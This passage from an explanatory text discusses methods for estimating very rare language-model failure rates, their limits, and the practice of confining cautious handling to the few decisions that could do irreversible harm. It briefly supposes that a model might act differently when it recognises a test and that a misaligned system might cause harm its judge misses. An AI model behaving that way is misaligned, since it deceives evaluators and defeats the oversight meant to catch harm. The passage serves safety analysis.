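The evidence is thinner for the very low failure rates needed when failures are irreversible. Parulekar and Liu estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only in models with one to four layers. They broke each probability into steps, much as nine successive one-in-ten chances multiply to one in a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends rare-failure estimation to commercial models that researchers can reach only through an online interface, but it claims accuracy only for rates that direct sampling could confirm.

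All these methods also need someone to specify the failure and a judge that can recognize it. They estimate how often very rare failures occur on average, which suits failures that arise by chance. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the estimate describes only its behavior in tests. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

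For irreversible failures, limiting the number of decisions that need the strictest treatment is often more practical. In the traffic example, choosing B over A loses an average of 3.1 points per decision. Over ten million such decisions, caution everywhere would lose 31 million points, but if only 1,000 of them could do irreversible harm, caution on those alone would lose 3,100. The developer then needs a worst-case guarantee for the procedure that separates the two groups, because even one irreversible decision placed in the wrong group would not be treated cautiously.
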